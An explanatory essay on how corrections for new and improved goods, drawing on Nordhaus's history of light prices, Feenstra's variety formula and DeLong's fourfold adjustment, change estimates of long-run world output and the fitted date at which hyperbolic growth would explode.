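# How corrections for new and better goods change the measured acceleration of world output

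## World output estimates, price indexes and accelerating growth

World output, also called gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Economic historians have estimated it for dates long before governments kept national accounts, and their figures show growth speeding up. In *The World Economy*, Maddison (2001) estimated that it had risen nearly 300-fold since the year 1000, with nearly all of the rise coming after 1820. Some curves that researchers have fitted to such estimates go to infinity within this century.

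These figures depend on price indexes. Statisticians use a price index, which is a weighted average of price changes, to turn money values into quantities. This method measures the gains from new kinds of goods badly, and those from improved versions of old goods not much better. A new-goods correction is a factor by which a researcher multiplies an output series to restore the gains that the price index missed. A correction may make the acceleration look even stronger, since the last two centuries brought electric light and antibiotics, but the result depends on when the correction adds growth and on what "stronger" means.

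### Population times income per head

Nobody recorded world output in the year 1000 or 1700, so researchers usually multiply an estimate of the population by an estimate of average income. For the year 1, Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimates a population of 230.8 million and an average income of $445 a year, which gives a world output of $102.6 billion.

Those figures are in 1990 international dollars. An international dollar is a hypothetical currency. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) explains that it should buy the same quantity and quality of goods in any place and at any time. This requires adjusting for inflation within each country and for differences in living costs between countries. The United States is the benchmark, so one 1990 international dollar buys what a US dollar bought there in 1990.

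Maddison compared countries' income levels only for 1990, then worked backwards using each country's growth rates. Errors accumulate over such long projections. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) shows that projecting from a single modern benchmark puts Swiss income per head in 1872 at over 150% of the American level, while a method that uses historical comparisons puts it at 67%. In a later OECD chapter, Bolt nonetheless concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark still gave the most plausible results. Our World in Data now publishes world output in 2021 international dollars, but it applies Maddison's growth rates before 1820, so only the levels differ from his for that period.

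Population is better documented than GDP per capita, but still poorly. For India in 1600, Maddison had estimates of 100, 125 and about 145 million, and averaged the higher two. Estimates for Mexico before the Spanish conquest differed far more. One scholar had proposed 4.5 million people for the whole country, and others 25 million for its central part alone. Maddison settled on 7.5 million, the midpoint of a range that a critic of the high figures thought plausible. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, describes the general approach as "educated guess-work" and cites error ranges of 25% for 1700 and 75% for the year 1. The published series mostly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later authors copied and adjusted earlier ones.

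Estimates of income per head are less reliable. Maddison took $400 a year as bare subsistence and assigned that figure, or one near it, to any society that seemed poor enough. In his 2003 tables, Japan, Latin America, Eastern Europe and North America are all at exactly $400 in the year 1. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, calls the pre-1820 numbers fictions. He calculates that $400 buys about 0.75 kg of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothing or fuel, whereas the hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators whom anthropologists have studied typically ate about 2,340 calories a day. English farm labourers in the 1440s earned the equivalent of 9 kg of bread a day, roughly six times the wage implied by an income of $400 per head. Clark points out that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his figures would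 show no growth in income per head between the year 1 and 1820.

Maddison distrusted old wage records as a guide to national income. The best-known English series covers building workers, who were perhaps 5% of the workforce in 1700, while many farm workers ate what they grew and servants received part of their pay in kind. This is a fair objection to estimating national income from builders' wages, but it does little to justify his $400 figure.

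For the shape of world growth, though, the quarrel matters less than its tone suggests. In Maddison's 2003 tables output rises 6.8-fold between the year 1 and 1820, and population alone rises 4.5-fold. If income per head had stayed flat throughout, as Clark's alternative implies, output growth over those centuries would fall from about 0.11% a year to about 0.08%. Both numbers are tiny beside modern growth, so the acceleration survives. The same tables give this record:

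| Period | World output at the start (billion 1990 international dollars) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 103 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 117 | 0.15 |
| 1500–1820 | 248 | 0.32 |
| 1820–1870 | 695 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,113 | 2.11 |
| 1913–1950 | 2,732 | 1.82 |
| 1950–1973 | 5,330 | 4.90 |
| 1973–2001 | 16,024 | 3.05 |

### What a price index can compare

Suppose an economy makes only bread and candles. In year one, people buy 100 loaves and 100 candles at $1 each, spending $200. In year two, bread costs $3, candles still cost $1, and people buy 100 loaves and 200 candles for $500. Spending has risen by 150%, but much of the increase comes from the higher price of bread.

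To remove the effect of price changes, a statistician prices the year-one basket at both dates. It cost $200 then and costs $400 now, so the price index is 2. A weighted average gives the same result, because the price of bread tripled, the price of candles did not change, and each took half of year-one spending. Dividing $500 by 2 gives $250 at year-one prices, so output has grown by 25%.

An index that uses the earlier basket is a Laspeyres index. A Paasche index uses the later basket, which costs $500 now and would have cost $300 at the old prices, so the index is 1.67 and output has grown by 50%. The two indexes differ because buyers shifted towards candles, which had become cheaper relative to bread. Bolt and colleagues, who set out the same formulas for comparing countries, see no reason to favour either basket. The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the two.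 Here it is 1.83, which gives growth of 37%. The economist Brad DeLong (1998), who extended the world output series back to one million BC, describes Maddison's figures as Laspeyres estimates.

So the choice of basket matters even when nothing new comes on the market. Now suppose that electric lamps first go on sale in year two. People buy 100 loaves at $3, 100 candles at $1 and 20 lamps at $5, and again spend $500. We cannot price this basket at year-one prices, because lamps had no price in year one.

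In practice the statistician compares the prices of bread and candles only, gets an index of 2 from either basket, and divides the whole $500 by it, so measured output is $250. This treats the $100 spent on lamps as if it had bought more bread and candles. People could have bought more bread and candles but chose lamps, so the lamps were presumably worth more to them. The calculation leaves out this extra value, which might be trivial or enormous, and the recorded prices and quantities are not enough to tell which.

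Improvements to existing goods cause a milder version of the same problem. A candle that burns twice as long for the same $1 counts as one candle unless someone adjusts for the improvement.

The missing growth is usually small between two neighbouring years, since most of what people buy was on sale the year before, but it may not be small over two centuries. It may also be uneven across the series, because new goods did not arrive at a steady pace. Correcting output by the same proportion at every date would leave all growth rates unchanged, as a change of units would, but a correction that grows over time changes the growth rates and possibly the pattern of acceleration.

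### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. At 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years. It gets very large but remains finite at every date.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises as a power of the level, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation is

g = sY^B

where Y is output, g is its growth rate and s is a positive constant. B is the scale exponent, the percentage rise in the growth rate that goes with a 1% rise in output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, who fits a version of the equation with random shocks, traces it to a 1960 article on world population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot.

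When B = 0, the growth rate g equals s whatever the level of output, so growth is exponential. When B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with output but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, for example, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. When B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so a world economy twice the size grows twice as fast. According to DeLong, the economist Michael Kremer calculated that human population followed this last pattern until 1950, with a growth rate roughly proportional to its size.

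The usual explanation for why a larger economy would grow faster is that more people produce more inventions, and an invention, unlike a loaf of bread, can benefit everyone at once. If larger output supports more people and more research, and these raise output again, the feedback can increase the growth rate as well as the level of output.

Doubling times show how accelerating growth can lead to infinite output at a finite date. Suppose B = 1 and output takes 100 years to double. Growth is then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. The series 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The doubling times shrink more slowly, but their sum is still finite, as it is for any B above zero.

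The exact waiting time takes a few lines of algebra. Since g is the growth rate, output rises each year by gY, or

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Define X = Y^(−B), which falls towards zero as Y rises towards infinity. Differentiating gives

dX/dt = −B · Y^(−B−1) · dY/dt = −sB

So X falls in a straight line. It starts at Y₀^(−B), where Y₀ is output today, and loses sB every year, and it therefore hits zero after Y₀^(−B)/(sB) years. Today's growth rate is g = sY₀^B, which means that Y₀^(−B)/s is simply 1/g. Hence

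waiting time = 1/(B × g)

With B = 0.5 and growth of 4% a year, the waiting time is 1/(0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years. The same formula holds at every later date, and it shows that growth rises most sharply near the end. After 25 years growth has reached 8% and output is four times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times under steady 4% growth. Growth is 20% a year with ten years left and 200% with one year left.

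The singularity year, which Roodman calls the explosion year, is the year in which the fitted curve reaches infinity. No real economy produces infinite output, and Roodman does not suggest that one will. The date is a feature of the curve, and at most a sign that growth must depart from the curve before then. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot put the singularity for world population at Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had already been slowing for decades, from 1.93% a year in 1950–1973 to 1.62% in 1973–2001 on Maddison's figures.

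The scale exponent, B, is only as stable as the growth rates used to estimate it, as a rough calculation from the table above shows. Using the midpoint level of output for each period, output was about 22 times higher in 1950–1973 than in 1500–1820 and growth was about 15 times faster, which implies a B of roughly 0.9 and a singularity in the mid-1980s. If the later period is instead 1973–2001, when output was higher still but growth had dropped to 3.05%, B is about 0.55 and the singularity falls in the 2040s. Two points are too few to fit a curve well, so neither date is reliable, but the calculation shows that B measures how growth at one end of the series compares with growth at the other.

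### Three meanings of "more explosive"

Suppose that someone corrects an output series and reports that history now looks "more explosive". This could mean that the scale exponent is higher, so that growth responds more strongly to the size of the economy. It could mean that the economy is growing faster today. Or it could mean that the singularity year comes sooner. In ordinary speech these run together, and they are easy to pull apart with the waiting-time formula:

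| Case | Scale exponent (B) | Growth now (% a year) | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.5 | 4 | 50 |
| Weaker exponent, much faster growth | 0.4 | 6 | 42 |
| Much weaker exponent, faster growth | 0.3 | 5 | 67 |
| Stronger exponent, slower growth | 0.8 | 2 | 63 |

If the exponent changes from its value in the original series to 0.4 and growth changes to 6%, a researcher could accurately report either that acceleration has weakened or that the explosion is eight years closer. With an exponent of 0.3 and growth of 5%, the world grows faster than in the original series, but the explosion comes later.

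The three measures are linked because the waiting time depends only on the product of the exponent B and current growth g. If both rise, the singularity year comes sooner. If one rises and the other falls, the larger proportional change determines whether it comes sooner or later. Something like this happened when Roodman switched to DeLong's output figures. The estimated exponent fell, but the median explosion year still moved nine years closer.

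Corrections for new goods may well produce this kind of split. They add to measured growth, which on its own brings the singularity year forward. But the exponent depends on the ratio of late growth to early growth, and a correction can raise both while lowering that ratio. Early growth was a small fraction of 1% a year, so even a small addition to it changes the ratio a great deal. Whether a corrected history is more explosive therefore depends on how many percentage points a year the correction adds at each date, and on which of the three measures is used.

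## How a correction for new and better goods is calculated

Economists have two main ways to handle a good that had no earlier price. One is to find something that both the old goods and the new one supply, such as light, and track its price. The other is to treat the good as new and estimate how much buyers gain from being able to buy it, which depends on how well they could have managed without it.

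### Pricing light instead of lamps

Suppose that electric lamps have just gone on sale in the earlier economy of bread and candles. A candle gives off 13 lumens, the standard unit of light output, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. A 60-watt bulb gives off 860, according to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*. A lumen-hour is one lumen sustained for an hour. If a $1 candle burns for eight hours, it supplies 104 lumen-hours, at $9.62 per thousand. If $5 pays for a lamp and enough electricity to run it for 100 hours, the lamp supplies 86,000 lumen-hours, at about 6 cents per thousand. The price of light has therefore fallen by a factor of about 165.

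An ordinary index would show no change, because the candle still costs $1 and the lamp enters at $5, after which only changes in its own price count. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, explain that when American statisticians bring a new item into the consumer price index, they treat the whole price gap between it and the old item as a difference in quality, so a lamp would be worth exactly five candles. New items also tend to enter late, after their prices have dropped a long way. The American index had no cars until 1935 and no video recorders until 1987, about ten years after people began buying the recorders in large numbers.

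The economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of a lumen-hour for the whole history of artificial light. He tested wood fires and oil lamps with a light meter, and assembled figures on light output and energy use for each device from the cave fire to the compact fluorescent lamp. A sesame-oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens per watt, the filament bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and the compact fluorescent of 1992 gave 68. The price of a lumen-hour is the price of fuel divided by the light it yields.

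In money terms, the price of light fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level by 1992. Nordhaus compared this with an index that followed the price of the energy inputs, which is closer to what a conventional index does. The price of light fell by 3.6% a year relative to that index. Over 192 years this compounds to a roughly thousandfold gap, so the energy-based index must have risen about threefold, as if light had become about three times as expensive.

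Nordhaus estimates the annual bias for light at 3.6%. This is an example of a correction rate, which is the number of percentage points a year that a correction adds to measured growth at a given date. However, Nordhaus's figure is an average over two centuries and applies to only a small part of output.

HumanProgress, an advocacy site, reports more dramatic figures from the same data, Nordhaus's estimates of how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. The estimates fall from 58 hours in the Stone Age to 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992, a 45,000-fold drop since 1800. But that drop combines cheaper light with higher wages, and conventional statistics already record much of the rise in wages, so using it as a correction would be a mistake.

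The basic finding seems secure. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) estimates that the real price of lighting in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. That figure is adjusted for general inflation and Nordhaus's 300-fold figure is not, so the two are closer than they look. Nordhaus has to assume that a lumen from a candle is as good as a lumen from a bulb, which probably understates the gain because it ignores the time people once spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps.

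The bias varied over time. Conventional indexes miss the most progress when one technology replaces another. DeLong (1998) notes in *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* that the unmeasured progress in light was fastest in the fifty years around the end of the nineteenth century. Applying a constant 3.6% a year would therefore put too much of the correction in the early 1800s.

### From light to all wages

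Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites a finding by Jeff Tsao and coworkers at Sandia that the world has spent only about 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. When a good keeps a steady share of spending, it contributes that share times its own bias to the overall bias. For light this is 0.72% of 3.6 percentage points a year, or 0.026 points. That adds up to about 5% between 1800 and 1992, so a thousandfold error in the price of light changes measured output by about as much as two good years of growth. The figures in the Equitable Growth post imply a gain of only about 9% even since Babylonian times (the post prints 90%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point).

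Any large correction therefore has to come from other goods, for which Nordhaus had much weaker evidence. He sorted consumer spending into three groups by how much the underlying technology had changed. Food eaten at home was in the group with the least change, and transport, home entertainment and medical care were in the group with the most. He then assumed a low and a high annual rate of bias for each group. The overall bias is the average of these rates weighted by spending, so if goods with a bias of 2 points a year make up half of all spending and the rest have none, the overall bias is 1 point a year.

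The results for American real wages from 1800 to 1992, with the annual rates they imply, are:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages | Growth (% a year) | Correction rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data | 13-fold | 1.34 | none |
| Low bias | 40-fold | 1.94 | 0.6 |
| High bias | 190-fold | 2.77 | 1.4 |

The range is wide because small differences in the assumed rates compound for nearly two centuries. Charles Hulten, the economist who discussed the paper, tested its estimates by working backwards from American disposable income per head, which was about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing by 13 gives $1,300 for 1800, at 1991 prices. The low-bias estimate gives $430 and the high-bias estimate gives $90.

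The last of these is very hard to believe, because $90 a year at 1991 prices is 25 cents a day, which would not have bought enough food to live on. Bresnahan and Gordon say that the estimates "strain credulity" and suggest two reasons. People may benefit less from each additional lumen or unit of horsepower. And a calculation that values everything by modern tastes leaves out what people in 1800 would have thought of modern goods.

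DeLong explains a similar result differently. He extrapolates a bias of 1 percentage point a year back to the 1860s, and finds that an average worker then lived like an American with $4,000 a year in 1998. He calls this "very unreasonable", because someone with $4,000 a year cannot afford most of the new goods and so has gained little from their invention. If this is right, no single correction holds at every level of income. This is a problem for correcting world output, because most of the world's people were much poorer than Americans for most of the period.

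A more general objection is that light is unrepresentative. *Quality Change in the CPI* (Hulten 1997) quotes Brent Moulton's warning that researchers tend to study goods they already suspect of a large bias, such as computers and prescription drugs. Nordhaus partly avoids this problem because he does not apply the rate for light to bread. But careful long-run studies exist for only a handful of products, and the rates for whole groups of spending are guesses informed by those studies.

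A rough check is to ask how much money a person would need to spend from the 1993 Sears catalogue to be as well off as with $1,000 spent from the 1893 catalogue, each at its own year's prices. Official indexes put 1993 prices at more than ten times their 1893 level, but Bresnahan and Gordon suspect that most people would say they needed only three, five or seven times as much money. If the official figure is taken as ten, those answers imply that the indexes overstate inflation by about 1.2, 0.7 or 0.4 percentage points a year. Bresnahan and Gordon did not survey anyone, but their guesses fit Nordhaus's low estimate better than his high one.

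### Valuing variety

Pricing the service a good provides works when an older good did the same job. In one of Hulten's examples, a new toothpaste is 10% better than the old one and costs $1.10 instead of $1.00, so a statistician can count each new tube as 1.1 old tubes and record no inflation. But Hulten sees no way to convert a video recorder into units of any earlier good.

For such cases, John Hicks proposed in 1940 that economists use a reservation price, the price at which nobody would buy the good. They can then treat the good as if it had always been on sale, first at its reservation price and later at its actual price, and include the fall in price in an ordinary price index. This is difficult because nobody observes reservation prices.

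Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, avoids having to estimate them by assuming a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number saying how readily buyers replace one good with another. If it is 3, a 1% rise in the price of one good relative to another cuts the relative quantity bought by about 3%. Feenstra assumes that σ is the same for every pair of goods and greater than 1. The least that a buyer must spend to reach a given standard of living is then

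cost = (sum of b · p^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where the sum runs over all the goods on sale, p is the price of each and b reflects how much buyers like it. Every extra good makes the sum larger. Since the outer exponent is negative, a larger sum means a lower cost.

Each good's share of spending is its own term divided by the sum. So if λ is the share that goes to goods that already existed,

λ = (sum over old goods) / (sum over all goods)

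Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−σ) turns the two sums into costs:

cost with old goods only / cost with all goods = λ^(−1/(σ−1))

This ratio is the gain from the new goods. If it is 2, people would need twice as much money to live as well without them. The formula needs no separate measure of how much people like antibiotics or television, because their spending already reflects it.

In the example with bread, candles and lamps, buyers spent $500 in the second year, including $100 on lamps, so λ is 0.8. The conventional calculation put output at $250. The gain is 1.25 with σ = 2, which raises output to $312, and 1.06 with σ = 5, which raises it to $264.

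Over two centuries the new goods take up much more of spending. Suppose that goods already on sale 200 years ago now account for a quarter of it, and that no old goods have vanished:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from new goods | Average correction rate over 200 years (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 times | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 times | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 times | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.41 times | 0.17 |
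| 10 | 1.17 times | 0.08 |

The fourfold factor that DeLong applied to world output since 1800 matches the second row. The last column assumes that new goods arrived at a steady pace, which the formula does not imply. If they had all arrived in a single century, an elasticity of 2 would imply a correction of 1.4 percentage points a year in that century and no correction in the other. To calculate the correction rate for each decade, a researcher would need to know λ for that decade.

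Vanished goods reduce the gain. The full version, which Feenstra (2009), in *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition*, sets out, multiplies an ordinary price index for the surviving goods by

(λ now / λ before)^(1/(σ−1))

where "λ before" is the share of earlier spending that went to goods still on sale today. If goods that have since vanished took 20% of spending 200 years ago, the gain at σ = 2 drops from 4 times to 3.2 times. Some losses are also hard to see in spending data. Bresnahan and Gordon mention the general store, where customers got company and gossip along with their groceries.

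### Why poor substitutes give such large gains

With a constant elasticity σ, buyers purchase some of a good however expensive it gets, so its reservation price is infinite. The gain from a new good is still finite because purchases fall quickly enough as the price rises. They fall more slowly when σ is low.

For a single good, the consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay) equals spending on the good divided by σ − 1, where σ is the elasticity of demand. At σ = 5, $100 of spending yields a surplus of $25. At σ = 2, it yields $100, of which $75 comes from purchases buyers would still have made at double the price, including $19 from purchases they would still have made at ten times the price. Nobody has observed buyers facing such prices, so much of the estimated gain depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. If σ is 1 or below, the gain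 is infinite because purchases don't fall fast enough as the price rises.

Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, accept that the method may overstate the benefits of new goods. They compare it with a more cautious calculation by Jerry Hausman, who replaces the demand curve with a straight line that meets the price axis. For a new good with 10% of spending, the gain then falls from 11.1% of spending to 2.8% at σ = 2, and from 2.7% to 1.1% at σ = 5.

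Diewert and Feenstra also tried their own constant-elasticity formula and a more flexible model of demand on sales of frozen juice in one grocery shop. The estimated gains from new varieties were about six times as large with the constant-elasticity formula, mainly because the flexible model found demand for those varieties to be about three times as elastic. The constant-elasticity model uses a single elasticity for every product, including close copies of something already on the shelf. Diewert and Feenstra still think it is more practical for statistical agencies, because the flexible model has far more numbers to estimate.

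Both approaches take purchases as evidence of benefit, which can be misleading when fashions change. If buyers switch to low hemlines one year and back to high ones a few years later, the formula could record a gain each time, although nobody would end up better off. Bresnahan and Gordon argue that people in this case want novelty, which wears off, but the model treats it as a lasting taste for variety.

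### What the estimated elasticities look like

Most estimates come from international trade, where a "variety" usually means a product from a particular country, such as French red wine. Feenstra first applied his method to six manufactured goods that the United States imported. Broda and Weinstein (2004), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, extended it to nearly all American imports from 1972 to 2001 and estimated almost 30,000 elasticities. They describe these as low, since they say values above 10 or 20 would leave little to gain from variety. The median elasticity fell over the period, which means imports were becoming more distinct from one another.

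Two of Broda and Weinstein's other results give a rough idea of the elasticity. The number of imported varieties rose fourfold, and the corrected import price index fell 28% relative to the conventional one. If all varieties had equal shares of spending, those figures would imply an elasticity of about 5. New suppliers generally start small, in which case the typical elasticity must be lower. Broda and Weinstein warn against counting varieties and use spending shares instead.

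Broda and Weinstein's correction to import prices is 1.2% a year, but the total gain is only 2.8% of GDP because imports are a modest part of what Americans buy. In *Globalization and the Gains from Variety: The Case of a Small Open Economy*, Mohler (2008) finds that the American gain between 1990 and 2006 ranges from 0.4% to 4.4% of GDP, depending on the specification. Feenstra points out that Broda and Weinstein ignore domestic varieties that imports may have driven out, and the loss of those varieties would offset some of the gain.

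These elasticities probably can't be applied directly to two centuries of new goods. They describe how readily Americans switch between French and Italian wine, while a correction for world output depends on how readily people could replace antibiotics, cars and telephones with the goods of 1800. Broda and Weinstein find that varieties are closer substitutes within narrower product categories, which suggests that elasticities across broad categories are lower and the gains from new goods larger.

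The history of light suggests that the elasticity between broad categories may be very low. Light kept roughly the same share of spending while its price collapsed. Leaving aside the effect of rising incomes, this implies an elasticity of about 1 between light and everything else, and the variety formula breaks down at 1. So the formula is most useful for new versions of a familiar product and least reliable for the great inventions, which matter most to a long-run correction.

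### Counting one invention twice

Nordhaus's method for better goods and Feenstra's for new ones are hard to combine, because almost any big invention can be described as either a new good or a better version of an old one. Bresnahan and Gordon note that radio was arguably a wholly new good, but also a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheaper concert hall with worse sound. Either description can support a correction, but using both counts radio twice.

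Suppose people spend a tenth of their income on light before and after electric lamps arrive, and the price of a lumen-hour falls tenfold. The cost of living falls by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26. This already includes what people gained by switching from candles to lamps, since Nordhaus's series tracks the price of light across the switch. Now suppose another researcher treats lamps as a new good with a tenth of all spending, assumes candles are still available, and sets σ at 2. The variety formula gives a gain of 1.11. Multiplying the two gives 1.40, which counts the gain from switching to lamps twice.

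The remedy is to assign each invention to one method. If light is priced per lumen-hour, it counts as an old good in the variety formula, even when it comes from a fluorescent tube. Only goods with no comparable predecessor, arguably including the first antibiotic, remain in the new-goods share. This makes the share much smaller than a list of modern products would suggest, which reduces the variety gain.

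Official figures can lead to the same mistake, because they already contain some adjustment for quality. For the items in one study that Hulten discusses, American statistical procedures attributed 1.76 percentage points of the 1995 price increase to better quality. He suspects this was too much. If a $3 packet of ibuprofen replaced a $2 packet of aspirin in the sample while related drug prices stayed the same, those procedures could count the entire extra dollar as quality. A researcher who applies a full correction to such a series corrects twice for some of the quality improvement.

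## DeLong's adjusted series and the objections to it

Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998) gives three versions of world output, all in 1990 international dollars. The adjusted series, which DeLong labels "Preferred", includes a correction for new goods. The unadjusted series, which he labels "Ex-Nordhaus", consists of the same estimates without the correction. A third version keeps the correction but makes a different assumption about incomes before 1820.

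The label "Ex-Nordhaus" is slightly misleading. DeLong took from Nordhaus the general argument that conventional statistics understate growth, but he based his correction on a rough estimate of how much people now spend on goods that nobody could buy in 1800. He did not use Nordhaus's prices for light or Nordhaus's assumed rates of bias.

### Reading incomes from population growth

DeLong took his population figures from Michael Kremer, who estimates 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800. Other published series are similar, except for one whose estimate for around 5000 BC is eight times the usual figure.

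Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones. In Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a historian of the ancient world complains that such compilers tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some census figures survive.

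DeLong used Maddison's 1995 estimates for incomes between 1820 and 1992. Asterisk's *GDP* reports that new estimates by Stephen Broadberry and coauthors replaced Maddison's British figures in 2015, after Clark's criticism, though most of the early data remain conjecture.

For the period before 1820, DeLong needed another method, so he estimated income from population growth. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with an additional $1,165 of income per head. The relationship no longer held after the war, when birth rates fell in much of the world. But if higher income had allowed population to grow before then, slow population growth in the distant past is a sign of low income.

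The tables imply that population would have held steady at an income of about $340, which is DeLong's figure for one million BC. The projection is therefore

income per head = $340 + $1,165 × population growth (% a year)

Roodman, who reverse-engineered the calculation, found that DeLong first averaged population growth over three neighbouring intervals. For the year 1, the intervals are 200 BC to 1, 1 to 14, and 14 to 200. Kremer's figures give annual growth of 0.063%, 0.045% and 0.057%, an average of 0.055%. Multiplying 0.055 by $1,165 gives $64, and adding $340 gives $404, exactly the unadjusted income in DeLong's table.

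Because population grew so slowly, most of the $404 is the constant. Projected incomes before 1500 stay between $331 and $530. Some movements within that range are odd. The world comes out slightly richer in 800 BC than in 1600. The figure for 1340, on the eve of the Black Death, depends partly on how fast population grew after 1400, because the three-interval average runs to 1500.

Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions can describe the long period before that. He also compared the projections with Maddison's later estimates. Maddison has income falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 in 1500. DeLong has it rising from $404 to $494 in the first millennium, then barely growing, to $512 in 1500.

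DeLong added more evidence for early poverty in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper. A preindustrial population with plenty of food can double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, but world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. He infers that food and other resources were scarce. He also says adult men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches (160 cm), compared with 69 inches today.

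Book and Sword disputes both points. Studies of skeletons usually put men in premodern Europe and the Mediterranean at 165 to 170 cm. Many early societies had ways of limiting births, so slow population growth does not show that people were hungry. The second objection is more serious for the projection, because the projection has no basis if population growth did not depend closely on income.

DeLong later paid more attention to changes in income before 1800. By 2016 he was citing work by Roger Fouquet and Stephen Broadberry, which found that income per head in most European countries changed noticeably in most years between 1300 and 1800. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* argues that the available GDP estimates show sustained but very slow growth before 1800.

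DeLong's third version avoids the projection by holding income per head constant before 1500, at $115 with the new-goods correction or about $425 without it. He describes Maddison's assumption that, after 1500, incomes grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe, by 0.1% in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and not at all in Asia and Africa. His table, perhaps by mistake, has them growing by 0.2% a year worldwide. The third version is close to the adjusted series in the year 1 and identical to it from 1850. The new-goods correction makes a much larger difference than the choice between these two series.

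### The fourfold factor

DeLong imagines keeping his income and spending it at current prices, but only on kinds of goods that people made before 1800. He would be "extremely unhappy", yet by Maddison's methods his real income would be unchanged.

To estimate the loss, DeLong uses theoretical models in which growth expands the range of goods. In some of these, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods on offer. He reckons that about three quarters of world spending goes to commodities that did not exist in 1800, which leaves a quarter for older ones. If each good takes the same share of spending, there must now be four times as many goods as in 1800. He therefore has output per head rising four times as much since 1800 as in Maddison's figures. He writes that he made this choice "somewhat arbitrarily".

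Both steps are open to question. Making output proportional to the number of goods means assuming an elasticity of substitution of 2, and a higher elasticity would give a smaller factor. DeLong's factor is also sensitive to the spending share. It is one divided by the share spent on old goods, so it would be 2.5 if new goods took 60% of spending and 10 if they took 90%.

DeLong gives no source for his figure of three quarters. The figure is at least consistent with Nordhaus's claim in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that most of today's consumption includes items that nobody produced at the beginning of the nineteenth century. But the share depends on how broadly one defines a good. A frozen chicken could count as a new good or as a chicken, and a flat with electric wiring as a new good or as housing.

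DeLong spread the factor evenly over the 200 years from 1800 to 2000. Quadrupling over 200 years requires a continuous rate of

ln 4 / 200 = 0.0069

so his correction rate is about 0.69 percentage points a year. This is close to the 0.6 points in Nordhaus's low estimate for American wages, but both numbers rest on guesses, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

His tables show how the correction works:

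| Year | Population (millions) | Unadjusted income per head ($) | Adjusted income per head ($) | Unadjusted divided by adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 344 | 93 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 170 | 404 | 109 | 3.7 |
| 1000 | 265 | 494 | 133 | 3.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 512 | 138 | 3.7 |
| 1800 | 900 | 722 | 195 | 3.7 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 788 | 300 | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,263 | 679 | 1.9 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 2,138 | 1,622 | 1.3 |
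| 1990 | 5,292 | 5,204 | 5,204 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,103 | 6,539 | 0.93 |

The ratio in the last column is constant up to 1800, so both series grow at the same rate and the correction rate is zero. After 1800 the ratio shrinks by about 0.69% a year. The two series meet in 1990 because DeLong measures everything in that year's dollars. By 2000, which was still in the future when he wrote, the adjusted figure is 7% higher than the unadjusted one.

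The correction mainly lowers estimates of past income. Income per head in the year 1 is $109 in the adjusted series and $404 in the unadjusted one. Between 1800 and 2000, income per head rises 34-fold with the correction and 8.5-fold without it.

The year in which the series meet does not affect growth rates. If DeLong had made them meet in 1800, early incomes would have kept their unadjusted values and average income in 1990 would have been about $19,300 instead of $5,204.

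DeLong has kept the basic argument. In introducing the 2014 reprint, he said that his thinking had changed on many issues since 1998, but he left the fourfold factor unchanged. *Pre-Class Assignment for Tuesday* (DeLong 2026) still assigns Nordhaus's lighting paper to his students at Berkeley.

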